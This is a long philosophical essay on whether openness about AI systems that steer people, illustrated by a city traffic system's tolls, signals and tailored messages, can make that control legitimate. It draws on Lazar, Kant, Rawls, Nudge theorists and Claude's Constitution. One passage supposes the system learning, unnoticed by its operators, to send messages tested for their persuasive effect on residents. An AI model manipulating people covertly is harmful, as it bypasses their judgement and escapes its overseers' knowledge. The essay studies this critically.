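# Whether openness about how an AI system works can make its control over people and their surroundings legitimate

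## The question and the terms it needs

Governments and companies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to steer people by arranging the conditions in which they act. A ranking program puts one news story at the top of a feed and buries another. A pricing program charges more for the same ride at six o'clock than at ten. An app leaves out a button, so users can't do what the button would have allowed. No one gives an order in these cases, so the usual complaints about orders (that the rule is unjust, that the official had no right to issue it) don't clearly apply. A common response is to ask for openness, so that people can find out how the steering works, what it is for and who is accountable for it. Political philosophers disagree about whether such openness can make the control legitimate, and whether it distinguishes the control from authoritarian rule.

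The transport office of a city of half a million people buys a trained system to cut congestion in the centre. A trained system is a program that works out its own rules from data instead of following rules written by engineers. This one sets the timing of the traffic signals, the price of each road at each hour, and the messages residents receive about when and how to travel. One of the people it steers is a home carer who drives between eight clients a day. Suppose there are four versions of this case, and in each the system works equally well, cutting her average trip from 25 minutes to 20.

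- In the secret city, the office tells no one that the system exists. The carer notices longer red lights at one bridge and a dearer ring road, and changes her route without knowing that anyone meant her to.
- In the published city, the office puts everything online: the pricing rules, the aim, the workings, figures on who pays and who waits, the name of the director. No council or electorate has approved the scheme, and the office hears no appeals.
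- In the authorised city, the office publishes the same material, residents have voted for the scheme, and a panel can cancel the carer's charge or order a change in the rule behind it.
- In the unexplained city, the office publishes the aim and conceals nothing on purpose, but nobody, its own engineers included, knows by what strategy the system reaches that aim.

In the published and authorised cities, the published account is true and a patient resident can follow it. Only the unexplained city has a system that cannot be fully understood.

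A city is a fair test, although most philosophy of legitimacy concerns states. The Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy's *Legitimacy* applies the standard of legitimacy to municipalities as well as to states and international agencies, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* notes that recent writers tend to consider it too narrow to restrict legitimacy to states.

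### Steering without orders

A no-entry sign enforced by a fine is a command backed by a threat. A driver can read it, ignore it and risk the fine. Environmental control steers people by arranging their options, information or surroundings, and it does not depend on anyone deciding to obey.

In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) illustrates the forms power can take with the example of Alice, who wants Bob to hand over his employer's secrets. She can threaten to have his arm broken. She can hack his computer so that it copies his emails to her server, which removes his option of keeping quiet. Or she can change what he believes and wants by showing him evidence that disclosure would benefit society. In all three cases she exercises power over Bob, though only the threat looks like the kind of coercion that theories of the state were built to address.

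Removing an option is the bluntest form of environmental control. Lazar's example is Horizons, the virtual world run by the technology company Meta, which puts a four-foot boundary around each user's avatar. Nobody has to forbid groping, because the software makes it impossible. The traffic system does something similar if it holds a side street at red all morning, which in effect removes the short cut. Making an option easier or harder, as a road toll does, leaves it available but can be hard to distinguish from a threat. A two-euro toll is a reason to leave later, but a toll of two hundred euros amounts to a ban for anyone on a carer's wages. The system's messages work on beliefs and wants. Some may be plain information ("the bridge is jammed until nine"). Others may use wording that the system has tested on thousands of residents and picked because people like the carer respond to it.

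In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) uses the term "pre-emptive governance" for ruling by designing unwanted actions away, so that rulers need not tell anyone to comply. The term also covers providing options that the rulers prefer, and nudges that a system keeps adjusting to each person's past behaviour. His contrast with law explains why openness becomes a problem. People cannot follow a law they have never heard of, so a government that wants compliance has to publish its laws. A retimed traffic signal works just as well on drivers who know nothing about the change, so the system is open only if someone deliberately makes it so.

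Lazar measures power by how strongly it affects each person, how much of a life it reaches and how many people it covers. He points out that a slight influence on each member of a large population can be a great deal of power over the population. Twenty seconds at a red light is too small a matter to raise these questions for one driver, but whoever can shift half a million people's journeys can decide which shops get customers and which streets get the fumes.

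### People acting through a system, and the system acting

When the director of the transport office caps the ring-road toll at four euros, the director exercises power, using the AI system as a tool. Suppose the system then learns from months of trials that a message sent on Sunday evening keeps one district's drivers off the roads on Monday, and starts sending it. No one in the office chose or expected this, and perhaps no one notices. On Lazar's account, an AI system itself exercises power when it makes decisions that materially affect people and that its designers and operators can neither foresee nor control. This does not make the system morally responsible or excuse the office, which still exercises power by running it.

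Lazar thinks chatbots already meet the description. The AI company Anthropic trained its model Claude on a written list of principles. The first version contained overlapping and conflicting clauses and did not rank them, so the model had to do much of the weighing. The distinction affects what the city can disclose. The director can publish the toll cap and the reasons for it, but nobody had reasons for the Sunday message, or at least nobody the carer could ask.

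### For what ends, in what way, by whom

Lazar judges any power by what people use it for, how they use it and who they are. Power has substantive justification if people use it for good enough ends. It has procedural legitimacy if its holders keep within limits, follow known rules and are open to challenge. They have proper authority if they have the right to exercise that power.

The invented case holds the first answer roughly constant, since traffic improves by the same amount everywhere. The cities differ in the manner of control and the standing of the people behind it. The authorised city has contestability, a working way to challenge a decision or rule and have it changed. The published city has no such procedure, and its director could triple the toll tomorrow. This exposes the carer to domination, which means being subject to a power that could interfere with her at will, whether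 or not it ever does. She may still have some resistibility, the practical possibility of refusing or opposing a power when formal challenge fails, since she and her neighbours can withhold the toll or block the bridge. It is harder to organise against a signal plan that no one has noticed.

The question of who may exercise power should be kept separate from the other two, because people easily mistake competence for a right. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) ask the reader to imagine a friend who spends impulsively and invests badly. You would manage the friend's money better, with care and by fair procedures, but you still have no right to manage it. Lazar gives a larger example. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Google and Apple chose a decentralised design for contact tracing on phones, which protected privacy but could not feed into the manual tracing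 done by health authorities. Lazar argues that even if the companies weighed privacy against public health correctly, the decision was not theirs to make in countries that had public health authorities for the purpose.

Some philosophers hold that power is legitimate if it achieves the right ends as well as any feasible alternative would. Stone and Mittelstadt answer that people can still have a complaint against power that produces good results. Apartheid South Africa was illegitimate, but it was right for someone there to enforce the law against murder. The good end justified that use of power, but it did not give the regime a right to rule.

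Stone and Mittelstadt argue that a legitimate power does not need new legitimation whenever its holder buys new equipment, but does when the parties or the power change. The council presumably had the right to run traffic lights, which replaced policemen at junctions long ago, as Engel (2026) observes in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. In the city, however, both the parties and the power have changed. The firm that trained the system now makes choices about traffic policy, much as Northpointe gained influence over pre-trial detention in the United States through its risk-scoring program COMPAS. And a right to time the lights does not obviously include a right to send each resident the message most likely to influence her.

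These writers use "legitimacy" differently. Lazar reserves it for how people exercise power and calls the right to exercise power "authority", while Stone and Mittelstadt use "legitimacy" for that right. A wider sense covers both and suits the city better. In this sense, power is legitimate when its holders are entitled to it and exercise it within proper limits.

### Legitimacy and the belief in it

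A power is legitimate in this sense if it is justified. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a power is rightful. Surveys measure this belief, which can be mistaken. Stone and Mittelstadt cite Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which the public thought were upstanding companies until their misconduct came out. They expect such mistakes to be especially common with automated decisions, partly because people grow reluctant to re-examine an institution once it has become part of daily life, as traffic lights have.

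Even a careful measurement can mislead about what people value. Political scientists distinguish input legitimacy (the right people decide, with popular participation), throughput legitimacy (the procedure is sound) and output legitimacy (the results are good). In a laboratory experiment by Engel and his colleagues, participants earned money by doing a tedious task and owed 30% of it in tax, which would go to organisations on a list of ten. The recipient would be chosen at random unless participants paid for some influence over the choice. The more influence they could have, the more they paid for it and the more of their tax they handed over. Most of them also believed, correctly, that other people would pick recipients they themselves found acceptable. Engel concludes that they valued the vote as a means of sending the money where they wanted it, although their payments alone could suggest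 that they valued participation itself.

Public belief in an operator's legitimacy still matters in practice, because an operator that depends on public support has a reason to behave better. But openness can move that belief and actual legitimacy in opposite directions. Engel notes that transparency gives people more information to judge by and also makes occasional mistakes widely known. A transport office that publishes its incorrect charges may lose trust, even though it should publish them.

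### What a city can disclose, and to whom

Transparency of process is openness about how people exercise control: the rules, the aim, the mechanism, the effects and the people responsible. An office can disclose any one of these and withhold the rest.

| Disclosed | In the traffic case | What someone can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | The formula that turns road, hour and vehicle into a price | Whether the carer's charge was correct |
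| Aim | The quantity the system minimises, such as total minutes of delay | Whether bus passengers count as much as drivers |
| Mechanism | How the system gets from traffic data to a signal, price or message | Whether it reaches the aim by acceptable means |
| Effects | Who pays more and who waits longer, by district and income | Whether the burden falls on the same people every time |
| Responsible people | The official who set the toll cap, the firm that trained the system | Whom to question, sue or dismiss |

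Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, distinguishes explanations that give the causes of an act from those that give the agent's reasons for it. A complete description of how the system works is a causal explanation, so the carer could not tell from it alone why the office thought delay more important than, say, air quality.

Whether an explanation is adequate also depends on who receives it. The carer needs to know why she paid four euros on Tuesday and how to dispute it. The public needs an account of the whole scheme that is good enough for a reasonably competent citizen to judge whether its operators have the right to run it and keep within their limits. Lazar calls this the publicity requirement. He thinks explanations are owed first to the political community, though scholars more often treat them as owed chiefly to the person affected. He also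 thinks that where each decision is minor but the total effect is large, explaining the system is more urgent than explaining the decision. The traffic case fits that description closely. An auditor can inspect records that the office should not publish, such as the movements of every car in the city, but then residents have to take the auditor's word for what the records contain.

### Why secrecy stays out of the definition of authoritarian control

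One could define authoritarian control partly by concealment. The political scientist Marlies Glasius comes close to this in *We Should Worry About Authoritarian Practices, Not Just Populist Leaders*, which defines an authoritarian practice as a pattern of actions that sabotages accountability to people "by disabling their access to information and/or disabling their voice". She has good reason to define it this broadly, because a definition based on practices also lets her identify authoritarianism within democracies. Her earlier article *What authoritarianism is … and is not* (2018) criticises definitions that treat authoritarianism as a leftover category, focus too much on elections and assume that only states can be authoritarian.

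The "or" in this definition is a problem for the question about openness, though. If blocking information is enough, the secret city's sabotage of accountability is authoritarian by definition, whether or not its residents have other ways of controlling the office. A definition that required secrecy would be worse, because any autocrat could escape the charge by publishing information such as the toll formula.

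The inquiry needs a definition of authoritarian control that takes no side on openness. One such definition is rule that those subject to it cannot authorise, limit or remove. Secrecy may well produce that condition, but someone has to show that it does. Whether the published city is authoritarian then depends on facts such as whether residents can vote out the mayor who appoints the director, or get a court to strike down the toll. The definition does make the standing of the governed central, so good results alone can never show that a ruler is not authoritarian. Lazar accepts this when he writes that "Benevolent, procedurally legitimate authoritarianism remains authoritarian".

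There are four views about whether these cities are legitimate. Those who think openness is enough hold that the published city is already legitimate, because residents who know the rules, aim, effects and people responsible can judge the scheme and act on their judgement. Those who think openness is necessary but insufficient, including Lazar, would accept at most the authorised city, because people cannot authorise or limit a power they cannot see, and seeing it does not by itself give them a say. Sceptics about trained systems object that real cities will tend to resemble the unexplained one, where residents can be told the system's true aim and still not know its strategy, so they learn little from disclosure. Others deny that openness decides legitimacy. They think it depends on whether the control does people good, or on whether anyone has a power over them that they have no means of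 resisting.

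## The view that openness makes control legitimate

The obvious complaint about the secret city is that nobody told the residents. If openness is enough to make control legitimate, the carer's only valid complaint about how the office steers her is also that nobody told her. Few philosophers would state the view so bluntly. The case for it draws on Immanuel Kant, John Rawls and recent writers on nudging, most of whom claim less for openness or require something in addition to it.

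### Kant's publicity test

In the second appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant proposed a test for actions that affect other people's rights. Such an action is wrong if its maxim, the principle the agent is acting on, is "incompatible with publicity", meaning that announcing it would defeat the agent's purpose. For example, if a large state announced a principle of annexing small neighbours whose land divided its territory, the small states would unite early enough to resist, or rival powers would step in, and the plan would fail. Similarly, a state could not find allies if it admitted that it reserved the right to break its promises to them whenever its survival was at stake. Kant reasoned that a plan that would provoke everyone's opposition as soon as they heard of it must do so because it threatens everyone with injustice.

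The test works quite well on the traffic system. Suppose the system learns that home carers can't postpone their visits and will pay almost anything to cross the bridge at eight, so it charges them more. Its principle is to charge most to those who can least avoid paying. If the office announced that, carers and their clients would protest, and drivers would start hiding any data that showed they couldn't wait. But the principle of charging more when the road is full passes the test. Drivers may grumble, but the toll works better if they know about it. An official can apply the test alone, before signing anything, without first settling what justice requires.

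A plan can depend on secrecy without being unjust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of police who plan to raid the local mafia on a certain day. Announcing the date would ruin the raid, but nobody concludes that the raid is wrong. The usual fix is to test a more general principle that the police can announce without harm, such as that they may keep the dates of raids secret.

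This repair permits too much. Suppose the courts' real goal is peace, and they keep the peace best if people wrongly believe the goal is justice. The courts could not announce that deception, but they probably could announce that officials may let people believe an institution pursues one legitimate goal when this best serves another. Kant did not specify how general a maxim should be, so an official can get almost any policy past the test by stating its maxim in general enough terms.

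The philosopher David Luban discusses this difficulty in "The Publicity Principle" (1996). He also raises a deeper one, which is why a plan should be considered unjust because it would fail if announced. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggests that the failure counts against the plan only if its cause rests at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. So we have evidence against the bridge charge if drivers thwart it because it exploits carers, but not against a fair toll that drivers thwart because they hate complicated formulas. This seems right, but it means that we must already know which objections are good, and the test was attractive largely because it seemed to spare us from working that out.

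### What officials could announce and what they do announce

Kant's test concerns what would happen if an ideally rational public heard the maxim, so an office can pass it without telling real people anything. The city that keeps its system secret might well pass, if the system only charges more on full roads. Anyone who thinks the carer has a complaint in that case needs a principle that requires actual disclosure.

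Luban offers a practical reason for that demand. He argues that the best way to make officials choose policies that could withstand publicity is to make it more likely that those policies will become public. An official who only imagines the public's reaction is apt to imagine the public being persuaded. John Stuart Mill made the related point in 1861 that people who know they will have to account for their conduct work out beforehand how they could defend it, and that this alone prevents conduct nobody could plausibly defend.

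The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick took the opposite view. He thought that an action could be right if done secretly and wrong if done openly, and that this opinion should itself be kept fairly quiet. His reasoning provides the best defence of the secret city. If commuters knew how the system worked, they might all rush to whichever road it had just cleared, and everyone's trip, including the carer's, would take 25 minutes again. Luban replies that this kind of argument requires leaders who are less ignorant than the public, and that we would have to look at how leaders actually get their jobs before believing that they are. This is a good reply to the general doctrine, but it does not fully answer the case where secrecy does save five minutes a trip. Anyone who condemns the secret city even then has to say that the carer is owed disclosure for its own sake.

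Rawls comes closer to saying that. His publicity condition is that people know the rules of their shared institutions, know that others know them, know that others know that they know, and so on. It isn't enough for each person to find out separately. If every driver in the northern district privately notices the longer red lights, each may think she is the only one, and nobody raises it. Rawls also wanted the public standard to be definite enough for people to know what it requires of them, to depend only on facts they can find out, and to let them check whether others are complying. An office that posted thousands of pages of pricing code would have published its rules without making them public in Rawls's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds one argument for the condition in his work, which is that people can freely accept the constraints on their lives only if they know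 what the constraints are and how they are justified.

Rawls was writing about principles of justice for a society's basic institutions, so applying his condition to a traffic system extends it. The condition has critics even when applied to those institutions. G. A. Cohen pointed out that in wartime Britain justice required everyone to "do his bit", although nobody could have said exactly how much that was. Defenders can answer that vague and uncheckable demands are tolerable when the burden on people is small compared with the good they do, and become less tolerable as the burden grows. A carer who pays four euros several times a day has a strong claim to know what the rule is and whether other people are paying too.

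### The argument from judgement

In *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein say that a government should not choose a policy that it "would not be able or willing to defend publicly" to its citizens, a principle they credit to Rawls. They apply it to officials who use nudges, which change how people encounter their options without removing any option or significantly changing its cost. In the traffic case, the messages are nudges but the tolls are not. Thaler and Sunstein defend the principle partly on the practical ground that exposure would be embarrassing or worse, but they consider respect for the people being governed a more important reason. Sunstein later argued that officials should actually tell people what they are doing and why, including any bias in human decision-making that they are relying on.

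Respect gives the openness view its central argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. People govern their own conduct by weighing the reasons they are aware of.
2. A concealed influence changes what people do without entering into that weighing, so whoever applies it bypasses their judgement.
3. Disclosure restores their judgement, because they can now take the influence into account and go along with it, discount it or refuse.
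4. If a person knows about an influence and does not object, she is acting on her own judgement and nobody is using her.
5. Control that neither bypasses people's judgement nor uses them is legitimate.

There is a good case for the claim about bypassing. In *The Ethics of Nudge*, the philosopher Bovens (2008) observes that the psychological mechanisms behind nudges "typically work better in the dark". In an old example he uses, people buying a car often add an expensive radio, but would never spend so much on the same radio if the dealer offered it only the next day. When someone points this out, they typically try to make their choices more consistent. Bovens concludes that they had been acting on a rule they could not identify with. Similarly, nobody who picks the first dish in a cafeteria line thinks, on reflection, that its position makes it worth eating.

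Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, apply a similar idea to digital systems. They define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. They think the harm to the victim's autonomy is deeper than any loss of money. A driver who gives in to a threat knows what moved her, but the carer who gets the Sunday evening message thinks she has simply decided to start late on Monday, unaware that the system has found the wording that people like her respond to. If manipulation is covert by definition, an office that fully discloses an influence is no longer manipulating people with it.

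That last inference oversimplifies a hard problem, because people can manipulate each other openly. A man might sulk until his sister lends him money, and she might see what he is doing, resent it and lend him the money anyway. Even if we didn't call this manipulation, he would still be wronging her, despite being open about it.

People may also be able to refuse an influence without knowing about it. De Marco and Douglas, in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, argue that a nudge need not be transparent to be resistible. The argument that openness makes control legitimate depends heavily on whether disclosure helps people resist, which is a question for experiments.

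The claim about not objecting is even weaker. The carer may know everything about the toll and keep quiet because she has eight clients waiting, or because no one at the office listens to complaints. Her silence is evidence of her own judgement only if she could object fairly easily and with some chance of success.

Besides, the argument is about influences on judgement, and much environmental control does not act on judgement. If the system holds the side street at red all morning, telling the carer about it does not get her through. A defender of openness can reply that, once told, she is constrained but not tricked, like a driver facing a no-entry sign. That is an improvement, but a no-entry sign is not legitimate merely because drivers can read it.

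### Announcing a method and detecting each use

Even where control does work on judgement, an office can be open about it to different degrees. Bovens distinguishes between transparency about a type of influence and transparency about each token, or particular use, of it. A school discloses the type when it announces "we arrange food so as to encourage healthy eating", but the token is transparent only if a pupil can tell that someone put the salad at eye level for this reason.

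Announcing a type of influence is clearly not always enough to make its use acceptable. *The Power to Nudge* (Schmidt 2017) quotes a passage in which Thaler and Sunstein imagine a government announcing that it will use subliminal advertising against violent crime and heavy drinking. They tend to think that the announcement would not make this acceptable, because people could not see the messages and so could not monitor them. But it would be absurd to require that everyone notice every nudge, since some people are not paying attention. Bovens's intermediate standard is that a watchful person should be able to detect each use. Schmidt develops this into the requirement that people can, with reasonable effort, find out about the general type and infer from it when someone is using it on them and for what purpose.

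He thinks that ordinary nudges meet this standard at least as easily as other public policies do. European shoppers would struggle to work out how farm subsidies and tariffs affect which vegetables they can buy. By comparison, employees can easily understand that their employer has enrolled them in a pension plan unless they opt out. He concedes that framing and anchoring (influencing a judgement by supplying a starting figure) may be harder to spot.

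Personalised systems make the inference much harder, and Schmidt's comparison does not settle their case. Everyone in a cafeteria sees the same salad in the same place, so one observant pupil can tell the rest. The carer sees only her own message, a worried one about being late for frail clients. She can't see that her neighbour got a cheerful one about saving time, and by next month both messages may have changed. If the office announced "we send residents messages that we have tested", that would be true, but she still couldn't tell how her own message is influencing her. To satisfy Bovens's standard, the office would have to do something like label each message as tailored, state its purpose and which facts about her the system used, and let her read the versions that other people received. The office could do this, at least when it has that information itself.

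Personalisation can also give people more control. Schmidt notes that some systems let people choose how, or whether, they are nudged. The carer might ask for only plain traffic warnings. But an office that offered her this choice would be doing more than disclosing, because she could change how the system treats her.

### A disclosure test for an AI model

Anthropic applies a version of the publicity test to the conduct of its AI model, Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train Claude, sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for the model. Its passage on epistemic autonomy, roughly people's capacity to think for themselves, offers the heuristic that it is a "red flag for manipulation" if Claude is trying to influence someone in a way that it "wouldn't feel comfortable sharing", or that it expects would upset the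 person if they found out.

Unlike Kant's test, the heuristic applies to individual attempts to influence someone, which correspond to Bovens's tokens. It also concerns how the particular person being influenced would react, whereas Kant had in mind an ideal public. The second condition is a useful addition because a flatterer may be comfortable with his flattery while the person he flatters would be hurt to learn of it.

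Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the line between manipulation and respectful influence can be ethically complicated, and they do not say that every influence with these signs is manipulative or that every influence without them is fine. Elsewhere they say that secrecy is often, though not always, a sign of an unfair process. The heuristic can err both ways. Some people would be upset to learn that a doctor chose gentle words for bad news, and others are so used to sales tricks that manipulation no longer upsets them. Like the rule in *Nudge*, the heuristic is hypothetical, so a model can satisfy it without disclosing anything. It also covers only influences that the model recognises as its own. Nobody at the transport office could have applied such a test to the Sunday message, because nobody there knew the system was sending it.

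### Openness as a means of control

Schmidt gives the best-developed argument that steering people can be compatible with their freedom if it is done openly. He is responding to critics who think nudging inherently leads to domination. They argue that a government dominates people unless those people control its power over them, that people cannot control a power they cannot see, and that nudges cannot be made visible enough. Schmidt accepts the first two claims but rejects the third. He expects that people who discover a nudge will mostly follow it if it suits their own preferences and ignore it if it doesn't, and he thinks a government should accept some loss of effectiveness for the sake of openness.

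He explains control with an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit. A man who wants to eat less sugar gives his partner the key to his sweet cupboard, on the understanding that he can have it back at a day's notice. The partner interferes with his choices but does not dominate him. If he had handed over the key for good, he would still have consented, but he would have lost control. Residents therefore need continuing information about a scheme, before and after it starts, and some way of acting on it, even if they raised no objection when they first heard about it.

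For this reason Schmidt says that transparency is necessary but not sufficient, and he adds democratic control: elections, courts and regulators that check the government, and organisations that scrutinise and contest its policies. This seems to reject the view that openness is enough. I think a defender's best reply is that people need not exercise this control all the time. Schmidt himself compares it to riding a horse, where the rider can leave the reins alone while the horse is going the right way. Residents of a working democracy already have newspapers, courts and elections, but in the secret city they don't know that there is anything to use these on. On this version of the view, openness is enough in a society that already has these means of control, and the office does not need a special vote or panel for each new system.

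By the same reasoning, private companies are a more urgent concern than city governments, because they rarely disclose their marketing strategies and their customers can't vote them out. Schmidt argues that open and democratically controlled nudging could help contain companies' power, for example by putting traffic-light labels on food whose packaging makes it seem healthier than it is, or by requiring internet firms to make stricter privacy settings the default.

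### Power that has no need to hide

Kant himself raised the most damaging objection to treating openness as sufficient. He said that his test can show that a policy is unjust but not that it is just, because someone with decidedly superior power has no need to conceal his plans. In his discussion of rebellion, the head of state can openly announce that he will put the ringleaders to death, because his power is irresistible. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it seems to follow that the stronger a despot is, the more of his principles will pass the test. If the published city's residents have no means of opposing the director, the director could post on the website that anyone who complains will pay double, and the system would still work.

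Kant also proposed a positive test. He held that maxims that *need* publicity to succeed agree with both politics and right, because a ruler who depends on the public's trust has to pursue ends that the public shares. This test would favour the posted toll, which changes behaviour only if drivers know the price, over the retimed signal, which works on drivers who don't know about it. But threats need publicity too, since the death penalty for rebels deters only people who have heard of it. Kant put off developing this second principle until another occasion, and as it stands it can't show that open control is just.

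The objection to the view that openness is enough is weaker where people already have ways to respond. There, people can resist the director, and publishing a vindictive toll would be politically stupid. However, openness then makes control legitimate only with the help of institutions that give the public some power over the director. Anyone who defends the view this way has to explain why legitimacy does not also require those institutions.

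### Verdicts on the four cities

Defenders of the view condemn the secret city, even though the carer gets home sooner. Those who demand actual disclosure condemn both the toll and the tailored messages. Those who ask only whether the office could have announced its principles would have to examine those principles first, and might accept the toll but condemn the messages.

On this view, the published city's tolls and signals are legitimate. Its messages are too, if a watchful resident can detect what each one does. The director's power to triple the toll tomorrow doesn't by itself make the tolls illegitimate, as long as the director would have to announce and explain the increase. The authorised city is legitimate for the same reasons. Its vote and appeals panel may well lead to a better scheme and keep the office honest about what it publishes, but the scheme would be legitimate without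 them.

The unexplained city divides the view's supporters. If openness only means concealing nothing, the office has done everything openness requires. But the argument from judgement depends on residents being able to take an influence into account, and they can't do that with a strategy that nobody knows. Someone who accepts that argument should deny that the system's control over the city is legitimate, at least where it influences what residents believe and want, even if its engineers are completely honest.

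## The view that openness is needed, together with authority and the power to challenge

Residents of the published city can find out exactly how the transport office steers them, but they have no dependable way to stop it. Schmidt proposed adding democratic control to openness. Lazar explains more fully why people need both, and why a vote would achieve little if the office could hide from voters how it steers them.

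### Why power needs limits and permission

Lazar's argument starts from three values that are at risk whenever some people have power over others. The director of the transport office might price the carer off the bridge through spite or carelessness. That threatens her liberty, which he understands as protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it. The director can also shape her working day without her having the same power in return, which threatens relational equality, the ideal of a society whose members recognise one another as moral equals. And if the director alone decides how half a million people share their roads, that threatens their collective self-determination, because they aren't making the decision together.

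A good enough end can outweigh these objections. If a flood is coming, the director may close every bridge without asking anyone. But Lazar points out that residents keep some grounds for complaint even then, and that a good end is not enough if the office could have achieved something comparable by less objectionable means. Saving five minutes a trip is not an emergency, and the office had time to ask. Lazar thinks people with power should normally try to remove the objections rather than outweigh them.

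Limits on power remove part of the problem. If the director has to keep to a known cap, charge similar drivers alike and answer for any breach, the carer runs less risk and residents have some power over the director in return. Authorisation removes the rest. If the director holds power only because residents granted it through democratic procedures, and residents can take it back, then residents are still running their roads together. These standards are less strict when little is at stake or when the matter is someone's own business. For example, a woman needs nobody's permission not to return an admirer's love, even though his willingness to do anything for her gives her power over him.

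Residents can't hold the director to a limit if they can't tell whether the director has crossed it. This alone makes some openness necessary. Lazar also makes the bolder claim that hidden power is defective even if nobody abuses it, because social relations consist partly of how the people in them understand them. On this view, someone who can't tell whether others are treating her as an equal does not have an equal relationship with them. This is debatable, because if the secret city charged everyone by the same fair formula, it would be treating the carer as an equal in one good sense, although she would have to take that on trust. But limits that nobody can check are very unlikely to protect anyone for long, so the case for publicity doesn't depend on the bolder claim.

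Lazar explains why authorisation needs publicity by comparing it with consent. Consent is doubtful when the person giving it doesn't know what she is agreeing to, and so is authorisation when residents vote to let an office do something unspecified. Consent also has to be visible to other people. If you lend your car to a friend and go abroad, a neighbour who sees a stranger driving off in it has good reason to intervene, unless you told him about the loan or your friend can show him the keys. People can also withdraw consent, but residents can't decide to end a permission they gave five years ago if they don't know whether it is still in force.

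### The litter constables

Lazar uses an example to argue that authority itself depends on publicity. A town's residents decide to appoint 100 special constables to deal with litter. A computer secretly picks them at random, notifies each one directly, and keeps no record. A constable then tells you to pick up some litter that you didn't drop. If she had authority, her instruction would give you some reason to comply and give bystanders a reason not to interfere. But she can't prove that she is a constable, and no one can look it up. Lazar concludes that the town failed to give her authority, because part of having authority is that other people know, or reasonably believe, that you have it.

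The example works well because everything else about the appointment is in order. The town made the decision collectively, the lottery was fair and clean streets are a decent goal. Yet the appointment has achieved nothing, since nobody has a reason to do what the constables tell them. That remains true even if "authority" is the right word for what the constable has, and you merely have an excellent excuse for ignoring it, as you would with a plain-clothes police officer who had left her badge at home. The two cases also differ, because someone can ring the police station about the officer.

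On Lazar's view, the example applies to the transport office even though the office gives few orders and its retimed signals work whether or not anyone accepts its right to retime them. He thinks that the right to govern corresponds to a duty not to resist or interfere with those who govern, and that a duty to obey is only one form this can take. Drivers could interfere by sending the traffic system false locations or taping over its sensors. Whether that would be wrong depends partly on whether the office has the right to run the system, which drivers in the secret city have no way of finding out.

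Publicity is not enough, because people may be able to check whether a power is legitimate, as the publicity requirement demands, and find that it isn't. Suppose the town had published a list of its constables, and the list showed that the mayor had appointed a hundred of his cousins without asking anyone. Everyone could then work out that the constables had no authority. Lazar gives the real example of the Facebook Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. He thinks that its rulings are often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but that it has no authority to govern because the company created it unilaterally.

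### Pre-Emptopolis

Governing by law automatically brings some openness. To show what happens when rulers no longer need the law, Lazar imagines Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual world where people spend most of their time and where the designers have made every forbidden act impossible. If you try to hit someone or steal their virtual property, nothing happens. Language models screen each message and block any that break the designers' rules on communication. There are no police or punishments, and the idea of obedience makes no sense because nobody can disobey.

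Political philosophers have mostly asked when a state may coerce people and why people should obey its laws. Neither question arises in Pre-Emptopolis, but we should obviously still ask what gives its designers the right to decide what everyone else can do. Lazar concludes that the basic question is about the right to govern, meaning the right to settle an institution or community's norms, put them into practice and enforce them if necessary. He doesn't expect anyone to build Pre-Emptopolis, since software always has flaws and people find ways round it.

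He calls publicity and resistibility "accidental virtues" of law. An accidental virtue is a moral benefit that a practice has only because of some practical limitation. For example, insurers historically couldn't tell who would be unlucky, so lucky customers subsidised unlucky ones, and insurance was somewhat fair without anyone designing it to be. If genetic sequencing lets insurers tell customers apart, a society that wants that fairness will have to create it deliberately and pay for it. Similarly, legislators need people to comply with their laws, so they have to publish them, and people can decide to break them. People can do so together and in public, and invite others to join them.

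Designers who block forbidden actions in advance don't need to publicise the rules or leave people able to disobey them, so neither will happen unless someone builds it in. The same is true of enforcement that catches everyone who breaks a rule. If the transport office takes tolls automatically from drivers' bank accounts, the carer and her neighbours can no longer refuse to pay, even though they still have the right to protest.

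The ability to resist is valuable even when nobody uses it. If people could oppose a ruler without much difficulty or risk and choose not to, Lazar thinks this shows at least minimal endorsement, whereas the compliance of people in Pre-Emptopolis shows nothing about what they think of its designers. It would not be enough for the designers to provide a virtual square for demonstrations. People who protest in person take a risk, which shows other protesters that they are serious, and it is hard to show the same commitment by clicking on something.

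### Pre-emption by law

The philosopher Jørgensen (2023), in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, objects that Lazar describes the law too favorably. Lawmakers also pre-empt people's choices, often by leaving something out of the law. Well into the 1880s, married women in the United States could not keep property in their own names or have their own bank accounts. The law did not have to forbid these things, because it defined a wife as an extension of her husband's legal person. Women could not have credit in their own names until 1974. More recently, the Italian city of Padua retroactively removed non-gestational mothers in same-sex couples from their children's birth certificates.

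Jørgensen explains these cases by distinguishing two kinds of option. Formally social options, such as being someone's legal parent or having a credit record, exist only because a social practice defines them, so whoever controls the practice can make them impossible for some people. Generic options, such as speaking, can serve many purposes, and it's hard to disable only some uses of them. For example, when people in Hong Kong, Russia and China held up blank sheets of paper between 2020 and 2023, everyone understood that they were criticising the government. Chinese internet users got past automated filters by posting blocks of text that repeated the words for "good", "yes" and "correct". For both kinds of option, it makes little difference whether the control is legal or algorithmic. She concludes that publicity and resistibility are accidental virtues of any governance that relies on people's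 compliance, and that much law doesn't rely on compliance.

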